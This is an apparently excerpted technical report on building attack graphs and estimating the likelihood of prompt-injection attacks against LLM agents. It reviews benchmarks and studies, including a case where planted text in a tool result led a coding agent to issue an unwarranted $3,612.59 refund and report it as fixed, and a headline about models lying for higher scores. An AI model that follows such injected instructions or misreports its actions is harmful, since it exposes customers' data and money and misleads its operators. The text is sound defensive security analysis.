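Collecting facts and writing rules takes time, so an analyst might ask a language model to draw the graph. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on attacks against cars. Eight models tried to reconstruct four published hacks, of a Jeep, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan and a BMW. Each model attempted each hack ten times, for a total of 320 graphs. The models received a description of the vehicle's electronics and material from a library of 12,786 known software flaws and 140 incident reports. The researchers left out the car's name and removed the hack being reconstructed from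 the library.

The main score, out of 100, measured whether the path would work. Once a step failed, all later steps scored zero. The three proprietary models averaged 59.0 and the five open-weight models averaged 39.2. Scores also varied widely by car, averaging 66.4 for the BMW and 33.9 for the Jeep.

The models did best on the first and last steps of the attack. They were at least partly right about how the attacker gets in 95% of the time and about the final effect on the vehicle 98.8% of the time. For the step where the attacker runs code, the figure was only 15%, because that step often depended on details of one manufacturer's software. The models invented at least one element, such as a flaw or protocol that doesn't exist, in 76.9% of the graphs. This rate ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.2 to 95% for Qwen3-Coder.

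The library made no measurable difference. The average was 46.6 with the full system and 47.8 with no retrieved material, which is within the margin of error. The models evidently relied on their training data, which may have included the hacks themselves. But they did worst on the Jeep, one of the most famous car hacks, so memorization alone can't explain the results.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded the graphs and also ranked first among the eight models. Pi and colleagues had two other models regrade half of the graphs, and the scores agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.74 to 0.84).

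It is unclear how far this carries over to AI agents. Newer models may do better, and a company can show a model its agent's actual settings, whereas outsiders rarely get a car maker's full designs. Still, an analyst should expect a plausible beginning and end and check the middle closely, which for the support agent means R and the permissions it depends on.

The approach in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* makes attack graphs easier to check. Language models write the rules, but MulVAL's reasoning engine derives the paths, and each step is marked as a fact or the use of a rule. An invented rule can still produce false paths, but a reviewer can find it once in the list of rules instead of looking for its effects in every graph.

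### What a missing path shows

A path in the graph is a reason to test whether the attack works. The absence of a path is harder to interpret, because it means only that the attack doesn't follow from the facts and rules the analyst entered, which may be incomplete or wrong.

A misspelled name or a missing fact can remove an attack from the graph. *ATAG* prints facts for the trip planner that call the research agent `travelResearch` in some places and `travelRsrch` in others. MulVAL would treat these as two agents, and the middle rule would fail because neither meets all five clauses. The facts printed for the email responder leave out the categorizer's model, although the attack passes through the categorizer. The published graphs contain both attacks, so the researchers presumably ran correct versions. But an analyst who made either mistake on a new system would see a graph with no attack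 and get no error message.

The analyst may also have overlooked a channel. Suppose the company filters every email so well that E, the hostile email entering the context, can no longer happen. If the inbox is the only source of outside text in the graph, both harmful outcomes disappear from it. But customers can edit the delivery notes in their own records, and the support agent reads these notes when it looks a customer up. An attacker could put the hostile text there and send an ordinary email asking about a parcel. The analyst probably thought of the database as something to protect and not as a way in. File names, calendar entries and error messages are easy to overlook for the same reason.

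An agent's tools can change after the analyst has finished. The agent may load a new one from an MCP server, or an employee may connect one without telling anybody. Scanning the servers' code helps but leaves gaps. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which traces data through MCP servers' code, covers only three programming languages, which account for nearly 80% of the servers in its dataset. If an agent can write and run its own programs, a list of tools hardly limits what it can do, so the graph has to start from what the agent's account and network connection allow.

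One remedy is to include edges by default. The analyst draws an edge from every source of text to every model that could read it, and assumes that an unfamiliar tool can do anything its account permits. The analyst removes an edge only for a stated reason, such as that the channel carries only dates. Someone then has to sort through many paths that no attacker could use, but the graph also includes paths through unfamiliar tools that would otherwise be missed.

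A missing path is also stronger evidence of safety in some cases than in others. If the graph shows no path to disclosure because a filter blocks hostile email, the system is safe only if the analyst has found every channel through which hostile text can reach the agent. An overlooked channel matters much less if the path is missing because the database gives the agent only the sender's records, since hostile text can't change the agent's permissions however it arrives. The analyst still has to be sure that the database correctly identifies the sender and that the agent has no other way to reach other people's records.

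The analyst can partly check the map against logs of past runs. If a log shows text reaching a model by a route that isn't on the map, the analyst can add the missing edge before an attacker uses it. Finding every logged route on the map is weak evidence that the map is complete, because the logs contain only routes that somebody has already used and that the system was set up to record.

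## How far attacks get in incidents and experiments

An attack graph shows which routes an attacker could take but not how far attacks usually get. Evidence of how far they get comes from published attacks, which researchers have sorted by stage, and from experiments that score each stage separately.

### The promptware survey

Brodt and colleagues went through 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of the seven promptware stages each one included:

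| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Six or seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 0 |

None of the 36 attacks had more than five stages. All of them included initial access and actions on objective, and all but three included privilege escalation, which here means jailbreaking. Persistence appears in 17 rows of the paper's main table and lateral movement in 11. Reconnaissance appears only once, in an August 2024 demonstration in which the hostile text got the model to look for targets.

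The table records command and control in two attacks, the October 2024 attack on ChatGPT and the January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot. In both, the attacker kept control through prompts alone. In two other attacks, on Anthropic's computer-using agent and the coding agent Devin, the attacker installed ordinary malware that received commands from a server. The table leaves command and control blank for these two, so they count as three-stage attacks even though the attacker gained remote control of a machine.

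The paper gives three different totals for attacks with four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction, and 22 when the table's figures are added (13 + 9). Counting the 36 cases one by one also gives 22, so that is the figure to use. The 15 covers only 2025 to January 2026. The paper also has smaller errors in its counts for 2024. At one point the text puts the number of attacks that reached five stages at two, but the table has three. It also gives the number of attacks with persistence as both five and six, while the table rows show five. The version listed on Schneier's website is dated 10 February 2026, and there seems to be no later corrected version.

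Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have covered steadily more of the kill chain. Attacks averaged 2.7 stages in 2023, 3.75 in 2024 and 3.95 after that. Most of this increase came between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 had only three cases. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the last period, but if two of the three-stage attacks from 2024 had included one more stage, the 2024 share would have been 75%, higher than the later one. The survey is therefore good evidence that attacks with four or five stages exist, but weak evidence that attacks were still getting longer after 2024.

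### Selection, and whether more stages mean more harm

The 36 cases are those that Brodt and colleagues considered prominent, and most are demonstrations by researchers, which affects the count of stages. Researchers want to show something new, so someone who wants to prove that an assistant's memory can be poisoned will build an attack with persistence, even if a thief could take the same data without it. Thieves have no reason to add unnecessary stages, and may never be found out. The count also reflects changes in the products, which gained memory and more connections to other software over these years. This made persistence and lateral movement possible where they hadn't been before.

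Every case in the survey reached the attacker's goal. Researchers seldom publish attacks that fail, so the survey can show which stages successful attacks used, but not how often attacks stall or where.

The number of stages is also a poor guide to how much harm an attack does. Brodt and colleagues consider remote code execution the most severe outcome, and the attack on Devin reached it in three stages. In November 2024, somebody posing as an administrator used another three-stage attack to take about $47,000 from Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a cryptocurrency wallet. Of the three data leaks with severity scores in the paper's references, CamoLeak, a three-stage attack on GitHub Copilot, scored highest at 9.6 out of 10. ForcedLeak (9.4) and EchoLeak (9.3) each had four stages. Three scores don't establish a pattern, but there is a good reason not to expect longer attacks to be worse.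 Attackers usually add a stage because they can't reach their goal without it, and each extra stage can fail.

Brodt and colleagues argue that an application with no persistent memory, no connections to other systems and no powerful tools is at lower risk than one that allows all seven stages. This seems right, because each stage that an application allows gives attackers more routes. But an attack that uses five stages doesn't necessarily do more damage than one that uses three.

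### Starting an attack and finishing it

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran many attacks on web-browsing agents and recorded where the attacks failed. They built the test on working copies of GitLab and Reddit, cut off from the real internet. The user asks for something simple, such as a comment on a post. The attacker can write posts, issues and comments, as any member of the site could, but can't change a page's layout or edit what other people wrote.

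The researchers chose these limits because they thought earlier tests were unrealistic. Some of those tests gave the attacker control of the whole page, but an attacker who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without using an agent. Others counted an attack as successful if the agent printed a set phrase, which harms no one. The 21 attacker goals in *WASP* are mostly things a real attacker might want, such as deleting the user's project, becoming one of its owners or changing the email address on an account. The researchers checked that each goal could be achieved on the site.

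Two user tasks for each goal and two injection formats give 84 combinations. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, still used the same 84 in October 2026.

Each run gets two scores. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) defines them, the intermediate attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, and the end-to-end rate is the share in which it completes that task. The last column below divides the second by the first:

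| Model | Started the attacker's task | Completed it | Completed, of those started |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

Across all the tests, agents started on the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of runs and completed it in 0% to 17%. Counting only completed attacks would make Claude Sonnet 3.7 look fairly safe, although it started on the attacker's task in half of its runs.

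Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' lack of skill. The agents got lost pursuing the attacker's goal, much as they did on long tasks for their users. A later abstract of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". The results for o1 fit this explanation, since it was built for longer reasoning than the other models and was about three times as likely as they were to finish an attack it had started. The comparison is rough because the models ran in different software. But o1 and GPT-4o mini both ran in a simple tool-calling loop, and o1 completed 14 of the 84 attacks while GPT-4o mini completed two.

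If the explanation is correct, the low completion rates were temporary. Evtimov and colleagues warned that more capable agents might be more exposed unless developers added protections.

### Half a million hostile emails

In *WASP*, the agents finished few of the attacks they started. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) found in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* that attacks on an email assistant can also fail before the assistant takes any action. They analysed LLMail-Inject, an existing public dataset of 461,640 submissions to a Microsoft challenge in which participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a message without the user's approval. For each submission, the dataset records whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether a defense caught it, and whether the assistant then called the mail tool with the destination and content the attacker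 wanted.

| Where the submission ended | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|
| The assistant never retrieved the email | 1.84% |
| The assistant retrieved it, but a defense detected it | 49.66% |
| It passed detection, but the assistant called no tool | 46.80% |
| The assistant called the tool with the wrong destination | 0.27% |
| The assistant called the tool with the wrong content | 0.71% |
| Full success | 0.72% |

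The first row is what remains after adding up the others. The hostile email nearly always entered the context, which is stage E for the support agent. A detector then stopped about half of the submissions, and nearly all of the rest stopped at F because the model didn't act on the email. Once the assistant had called the tool, 42% of the attacks succeeded completely (0.72 out of 1.70). This is the opposite of the pattern in *WASP*, probably because the attacker's task was so easy. Almost any assistant that can be persuaded to send an email is able to send it. The data have no stage like R, in which the agent reads other customers' records, so they don't show how many attacks would have failed there.

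A separate table in the paper reports tool calls for 11.11% of the submissions in the first phase of the challenge and 6.31% in the second. That is about 10% overall, compared with 1.7% in this breakdown, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the assistant also called the tool for many emails that a defense had flagged. If so, the model followed the attackers' instructions far more often than the breakdown suggests, and the detectors prevented most of the damage. The rate of full success is 0.72% either way.

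The 0.72% rate is the share of submitted emails that succeeded, not the share of attackers who did. Participants were trying to win and could revise their emails after each failure, and about 3,300 emails succeeded. A calculation of an attack path's likelihood needs to account for such repeated attempts. The rate also comes from older models. Hashmi and colleagues don't name them, but the dataset appeared in 2025, so the models date from that year or earlier.

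### Why random splits flatter detectors

Hashmi and colleagues also trained detectors to predict how far an email would get. They scored the detectors by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. They first split the data at random into training and test sets, then trained on the first phase of the challenge and tested on the second.

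| What the detector predicts | F1, random split | F1, first phase to second |
|---|---|---|
| The email passes the defense | 0.821 | 0.457 |
| The assistant calls a tool | 0.527 | 0.077 |
| The attack fully succeeds | 0.167 | 0.000 |

A random split overstates a detector's performance because the challenge's scenarios, and emails that resemble each other, appear in both the training and test sets. The detector can learn what those emails look like without learning what makes an attack work. Training on earlier attacks and testing on later ones is closer to real use, because a company can only train on attacks that have already happened. Even when the researchers chose the best alarm threshold in hindsight, F1 for full success on the second phase was only 0.024.

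The paper also reports that later stages are easier to predict than earlier ones, but the F1 scores it compares are misleading because F1 depends on how common an outcome is. On the second phase, F1 was 0.939 for predicting whether a tool call had the correct destination, and only 0.053 for predicting whether an email that had passed the defense would lead to a tool call. About 84% of the tool calls in the breakdown above had the right destination, so a detector that always predicted "correct" would score about 0.91. AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks cases (0.5 is guessing), isn't inflated in this way, and it was higher for the tool call (0.704) than for the destination (0.625). Checking where an outgoing email is addressed may still be a good defense, since a program can compare the address with a list, but these results don't show that a trained detector does it well.

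### Staged attacks on coding agents

Both experiments so far used agents that are now old, and many of the attacks were crude. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested attacks tailored to each task on two much newer agents, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex running on GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in their ordinary software, but with simulated tools for actions such as refunds.

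The researchers first had each agent carry out 320 harmless tasks in eight areas, including order handling, email, code review and system administration. They then generated attacks in the following way:

1. A language model studies the full record of one harmless run. It designs an attack with a fixed goal, such as exposing data or changing a payment, and chooses where to plant the hostile content, for instance in a file, a memory or a tool's result.
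2. The researchers' software plants the content and runs the same task again from the same starting point. Nothing else changes, and the attack can't adapt during the run.
3. Another model judges whether the agent reached the attacker's goal because of the planted content.
4. If the attack failed, a model works out why, and the designer may try again with a new attack.

The researchers counted only attacks with at least two steps that each contributed to the goal. They excluded runs in which the agent dropped the user's task, since a user would notice that without any special tool.

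| Stage of selection | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of run, goal and planting place that the researchers scheduled | 837 | 1,016 |
| Combinations in which the attack reached its goal | 505 | 765 |
| Of those, attacks with at least two steps that kept the task going | 502 | 757 |
| Selected for human review | 256 | 256 |
| Confirmed | 240 | 239 |

Liu and colleagues warn against reading the yields, 60% for Claude Code (505 of 837) and 75% for Codex, as success rates. The yields depend on how the researchers allocated attempts. Each combination got one to three attempts on Claude Code and two on Codex, and the scheduler prioritized the combinations it had used least and skipped any that had already worked on the same run. The nearly equal final totals are even less informative, because the researchers picked 256 attacks for each agent, at most one for each harmless run.

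This kind of attack is possible across a wide range of tasks. Every one of the 320 harmless runs on each agent led to at least one attack that the judging model scored as successful. The judge was sometimes wrong, as human reviewers rejected 33 of the 512 attacks they checked, or about 6%. The attacker in this study is also well informed, and can watch a similar agent do a similar task and revise the attack before the real run. An outsider who writes to a company's support address usually can't do that, although somebody who buys the same product might.

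Of the 479 confirmed attacks, 62 had the minimum of two steps, 237 had three and 180 had four or more. The agent still delivered the user's work in full in 387 attacks, and an altered or shortened version in the other 92. Users who judged an agent by its finished work would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

In one attack, the agent was reconciling a shop's refunds. It made two refunds that were due and noted that a third order had already been refunded. But the system's response to one of the refunds it made contained a planted note saying that the third order's refund had bounced. The agent confirmed that the order, amount and payee matched genuine records, then made an extra refund of $3,612.59. It listed this in its report as a problem it had fixed.

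The agent's care helped the attacker here. A less capable agent might have ignored the note or failed to connect it with the right order. This one sensibly checked the details of the refund, but it didn't check the claim that the money had bounced. In *WASP*, agents began attacks but were unable to complete them, whereas 87% of the confirmed attacks by Liu and colleagues took the agent through three or more steps. Liu and colleagues selected those attacks because they worked, so the figure can't be compared with a success rate. But it does show that companies using agents like these can no longer count on the agents being unable to follow several steps.

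### What a low end-to-end rate can mean

If a company sends its support agent 100 hostile test emails and no records leak, the result could mean that a defense works, that the agent is too weak to finish the attacker's task, or that the emails were poor attacks. More than one of these can be true, and they have different implications for how secure the agent will be next year.

An attack may fail because the agent is too weak to carry it out. For example, the model may follow the instructions in a malicious email but fail to write a working database query. The company is then safe only until it upgrades the model, because the same email could work on a more capable one.

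An end-to-end rate is the product of two rates:

*P(completed) = P(started) × P(completed | started)*

An attack's end-to-end success rate is the rate at which the agent starts the attacker's task multiplied by the share of started tasks it finishes. For o1 in *WASP*, this is 0.857 × 0.194, or about 0.17. Suppose that a newer model resists attacks much better and starts the attacker's task at a rate of only 0.40, but finishes 90% of the tasks it starts. Its end-to-end rate would be 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, about twice that of o1.

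By July 2026, the original *WASP* attacks no longer succeeded against recent models, according to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026). Resistance had improved enough to prevent the feared rise in successful attacks, at least for attacks that developers had been able to study for more than a year.

Some tests report low success rates because their attacks are weak. After strengthening the attacks, *Untrusted Content Masking* measured a 17% success rate (±8 points) against Claude Sonnet 4 with no defense. The paper calls this a lower bound because better attacks might succeed more often. *MUZZLE* (2026), a system that searches for attacks automatically, reached its goals in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for *WASP*'s fixed wording. That comparison favors *MUZZLE* because it used only goals for which a working attack had already been confirmed. Even so,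 a gap this large means that a test with fixed wording can badly underestimate the risk.

When attacks fail because they are poorly made, the success rate can rise without any change to the company's system, because attackers share what works. A model upgrade could lower the rate if the new model recognizes more attacks, or raise it if the model is better at carrying out the ones it misses.

Tests can go out of date in the same way. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by turning current tests of agents' ordinary abilities into security tests. It finds places where an attacker could insert text, then searches for wording that works against the particular agent and its defenses. Across three such test suites, no defense tested did well on both security and usefulness.

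One proposed rule for what should count as an attack allows people with a legitimate role in the task to influence the agent, within limits, through the text it reads. A job applicant may describe their qualifications, even falsely, but can't claim that the personnel department has approved them. By this rule, a customer who lies to a support agent about a missing parcel is committing ordinary fraud, while one who writes that a manager has already approved a refund is attempting an injection. A test that counted both as attacks would give a success rate that mixes the agent's failures with lies that would fool human staff too.

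**A defense works.** How widely the result applies depends on which defense stopped the attack. If the model refused, the result holds only for that model and those attacks, whereas a control outside the model should still stop the attack after the model is replaced.

*Untrusted Content Masking* tests a control of the second kind. Its software hides everything on a web page that outsiders could have written. The agent can ask a separate model about the hidden text, but that model may answer only in a fixed form, such as yes or no, a number or a date. If the agent needs free text, a person must approve it first. None of the strengthened attacks succeeded, and the researchers argue that stronger ones wouldn't either, because such answers can't carry instructions. The protection depends on labeling the page correctly. When the researchers mislabeled the attacker's text as trusted, 6% of the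 attacks worked.

They also tried the defense that comes with *WASP*, which only adds a warning to the model's prompt. With the warning, 8% of attacks succeeded (again give or take 8 points), compared with 17% without it. These ranges overlap, so the test doesn't show whether the warning helped.

### Telling the explanations apart

The intermediate rate, which measures how often the agent starts the attacker's task, is the most useful. If the agent often starts the task but rarely finishes it, the model isn't resisting the attacks, and the company should find out what stops them later. If the agent rarely starts, either the model resists well or the attacks are weak, and the company can only tell which by testing better attacks.

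A company can check whether an agent is too weak to carry out an attack by giving it the attacker's task as a legitimate request. If a support agent can't collect every customer's record into one message when an employee asks it to, then its failure to do so after reading a hostile email is weak evidence that it is secure.

*ceLLMate* (2025) shows how to test the controls separately from the model. Its defense limits what an agent can do in a browser. The researchers thought *WASP*'s fixed attacks were too weak to test this defense, so they replaced the agent with a script that carried out the attacker's steps directly, as if the model had been fully compromised. The defense blocked all 12 attempts to create a deploy token, a kind of access key, on GitLab. Because no model took part, a more capable one wouldn't change this result. But the test covers only one attacker goal on one site, and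 the defense might miss a harmful action that its rules don't cover.

Researchers who test a defense with a live model should also record why each attack failed, because an agent sometimes ignores hostile text without any help. *Prismata* (2026), another defense for web agents, therefore reports both the share of attacks that succeed and the share that the defense itself neutralized. On one set of *WASP* attacks, only one attack worked without the defense, and none worked with it. *Prismata*'s other tests are stronger evidence, because an average of 85.5% of attacks succeeded without the defense and 0.7% succeeded with it.

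For the support agent, this means logging E, F, R and the exits separately in every test. If the model follows the instructions in 60 of the 100 emails, and all 60 attacks fail because the database returns only the sender's record, the company can upgrade the model without much worry about this attack. If they fail because the model keeps writing faulty queries, the company should fix the agent's permissions before upgrading.

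## Calculating the likelihood of a path

Once a company has a success rate for each step of an attack, it can calculate how likely the whole attack is to succeed. For steps that must all happen, it multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. For alternative steps, it calculates the chance that at least one works, which is one minus the product of their chances of failing. This formula holds only if the alternatives are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another.

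### One hostile email

Suppose an attacker sends the support agent one email. With the invented values below, the chance that at least one exit works is 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4) = 0.7.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it | Probability that the attack gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| E: the email enters the context | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| F: the model follows it | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| R: the agent reads other customers' records | 0.8 | 0.144 |
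| X1 (email, 0.5) or X2 (staff chat, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.1008 |

One email therefore leads to a disclosure about 10.1% of the time.

Counting only the better exit gives 0.144 × 0.5, or 7.2%. This is correct for an attacker who tries only outgoing mail, but too low for one who tries both exits. (ATAG similarly keeps only the highest score when several rules produce the same condition.) Adding the two paths, 7.2% and 5.8%, gives 13.0%, which is too high because it double-counts the cases where both exits work. Treating the two complete paths as independent gives 12.5%, which is also wrong because they share E, F and R. The analyst has to combine the exits first and then multiply by the probability of the shared steps.

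The exits may not be independent either. Suppose the model sometimes refuses to send records anywhere, so that X2 works only when X1 does. The chat then adds nothing, and the probability is 7.2%. If the two exits never both work, it is 13.0%. Even if an analyst doesn't know how the exits are related, the probability must lie between these two figures.

In MATRA, Van hamme and colleagues use a weakest-link rule, which gives the path the value of its least likely step, here 0.2. That is good enough for ranking scenarios, but it is only an upper limit on the probability of the attack. It would stay at 0.2 even if the attack needed five more steps that each worked half the time.

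The calculation also requires each step's success rate among the attempts that reached that step. In Wang and colleagues' tests on OpenClaw, multiplying the rate for planting false knowledge by the rate for acting on it gives 52.5%, but the whole attack succeeded only 44.2% of the time. The researchers measured the second rate after making sure the false knowledge was in place, and the attacks themselves may have planted it less completely.

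### Ten hostile emails

Attackers can write more than once. If ten emails are independent attempts, the chance that at least one leads to a disclosure is

*1 − (1 − 0.1008)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65*

Now suppose that the attacker's email either always or never sways this particular model, and the company doesn't know which. The 0.2 then describes the company's uncertainty about its model, and sending the email again doesn't give the attacker a new chance at F. If the email does sway the model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so the chance of at least one disclosure is

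*0.2 × [1 − (1 − 0.504)¹⁰] ≈ 0.20*

The probability of disclosure for a single email is 10.1% in both cases, so testing one email per model can't tell them apart. The average number of disclosures in ten attempts is also about one in both. If the attempts are independent, the company will probably suffer one or two disclosures. In the second case, it has an 80% chance of suffering none and a 20% chance of suffering about five. If the first disclosure causes most of the damage, because the attacker gets the whole database, the company is much better off in the second case.

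A single success is also more alarming in the second case. If an email sent on Monday leads to a disclosure, the company learns that the email works on its model, and the chance that the same email succeeds on Tuesday rises from 10.1% to 50.4%. If the attempts were independent, the chance would stay at 10.1%.

The outcomes of real attempts are probably partly correlated. The attempts share a model and often an author, but an email that failed once may work later, and attackers can change the wording.

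### Published success rates by number of attempts

Figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show this dependence. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found these success rates for strong prompt injections:

| Attempts | Measured | If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
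| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

A simple mixture model comes close to the measured figures. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of the cases and no chance in the rest, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three figures can't establish that this is what happened, and some of the remaining cases might well succeed after a thousand attempts. But they do show that raising a single-attempt rate to a power gives the wrong result because the cases left after the early attempts are disproportionately the hard ones.

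The newest independent figures come from Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Attackers who hid instructions in content compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that the 15 attacks were different. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

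| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

Anthropic also published results for an indirect prompt injection benchmark in July 2026, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt against Claude Opus 5 and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the benchmark had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which covered coding, using tools and operating software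 through its screen. Gray Swan also built this benchmark, but the tracker may use different attacks, so the small gap between 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon doesn't show which model is safer.

The setting can affect an attack's chance of success as much as the model does. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated software through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Neither setting's results are a safe estimate for a company's email agent.

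An attack that scores zero in testing may also still have some chance of success. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's product safeguards on. This is a very good result, but if the scenarios were independent trials, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

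An analyst also can't substitute one of these rates directly for F in the table. The tests deliver the hostile text to the model, so E has already happened. They usually count a success only when the agent carries out the attacker's task, so the rate covers F and some of what follows. Multiplying it by R and the exits would count those obstacles twice and make the support agent look safer than it is.

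### Shared causes

Failures of different agents can also be dependent. Suppose the attacker needs both the support agent and the billing agent to follow hostile text, and each does so with probability 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability that both do so is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both run on the same model and the same text works on both or neither, the probability is 0.2, five times as high.

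The effect reverses if the attacker needs only one of the two agents to follow the text. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if the agents are independent and 0.2 if they are completely dependent. A shared model therefore helps an attacker who has to get past several agents in a row, but hurts one who needs to get past only one of several.

Using different models for the two agents reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes a public competition in which attackers caused about one policy violation every 25 chats, and 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models. So an attack that has worked once is far more likely than an average chat to work elsewhere. This is partly because successful attacks are better written, but the attacker's skill is still a shared cause of success against both agents.

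Both agents may also share a cause outside the model, such as a poisoned document they both load or a database account they both use. The analyst can add such a cause to the graph as its own node, calculate the path's likelihood once with the cause present and once without it, and average the two results, weighted by how likely each case is. The calculation for ten emails treated the model's susceptibility the same way.

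### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which the probability of each event depends on the events with arrows pointing to it. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Liu and Man first combined Bayesian networks with attack graphs in 2005.

Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray (2012), in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, developed a way to calculate the likelihood of an attack on ordinary computer networks. Each node is a condition that is true or false, such as "the attacker controls the file server". Each arrow has the probability that an attacker who has one condition can gain the next. If a node requires all its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), the paper multiplies the arrows' probabilities. If any one parent is enough, it subtracts the product of the arrows' failure probabilities from one, counting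 only parents the attacker has already reached. The administrator subjectively estimates the probability that an attack begins.

The network can then be useful during an attack, because evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. In the paper's small example, an administrator puts the chance of a remote attack at 0.7. The attacker can get into a file server through a flaw in either of two programs. Before any evidence, the chance that the attacker has exploited the second program is 0.49, and the chance that the server has fallen is 0.606. Exploiting the second program always gives the attacker the server. If the administrator discovers that the server has fallen, Bayes' theorem gives

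*P(second program exploited | server fallen) = 1 × 0.49 / 0.606 ≈ 0.81*

The support agent's probabilities change in the same way. The table assumes that the company knows an attacker has sent one email:

| Event | Before any evidence | The database log shows R | Records turn up outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| F | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| R | 14.4% | 100% | 100% |
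| X1 | 7.2% | 50% | 71% |
| X2 | 5.8% | 40% | 57% |
| Disclosure | 10.1% | 70% | 100% |

If the log shows R, disclosure becomes much more likely, and the company can also conclude that the model followed the email. In the last column, the leak makes both exits more likely than before. If the mail log confirms that the records left by email, the chance that they also left through the chat falls back to 40%, because the email already explains the leak. If the mail log rules out X1, the records must have left through the chat.

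In practice, the company may not know it is under attack. Suppose one email in 1,000 is hostile, and the agent also reads other customers' records by mistake on one harmless email in 1,000. Among 10,000 emails, attacks will cause about 1.4 of these lookups and mistakes about 10, so such a lookup has only about a 13% chance of coming from an attack. It is well worth investigating, but it doesn't justify the certainty in the table.

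Poolsappasit and colleagues suggest a related correction for graphs that may be missing a route. In their model, a node has probability zero if the attacker has none of the conditions that lead to it, so evidence that the attacker reached the node proves that at least one earlier step occurred. An administrator who suspects a missing route can replace the zero with a small number, so that the evidence has less effect on the estimated probabilities of the earlier steps.

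Their formula for combining several pieces of evidence is less convincing because it treats the pieces as independent. For the support agent, it would put the chance of seeing both F and R at 0.18 × 0.144, or 2.6%. The true figure is 14.4%, since R never happens without F here. Software that works with the whole network avoids this mistake. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, proposed efficient ways to calculate the exact probabilities and tested them on artificial graphs.

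For AI agents, the step probabilities would also have to come from a different source. Poolsappasit and colleagues derive theirs from the standard severity scale for software flaws, using its ratings of how easily an attacker can reach and exploit a flaw. Those ratings don't measure how often a particular model follows instructions in a hostile email, so a company would need test results instead.

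A bigger obstacle is that a Bayesian network can't contain cycles, while attack graphs almost always do, as *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) points out. Poolsappasit and colleagues ignore cycles because, they argue, an attacker gains nothing by returning to a condition already reached. This works for a loop that only leads back to its start, but not for the support agent and the billing agent if strangers can write to both, since an attacker could then start at either one. The analyst can instead copy every node for each time period and draw arrows only from earlier copies to later ones, though the network grows with every period.

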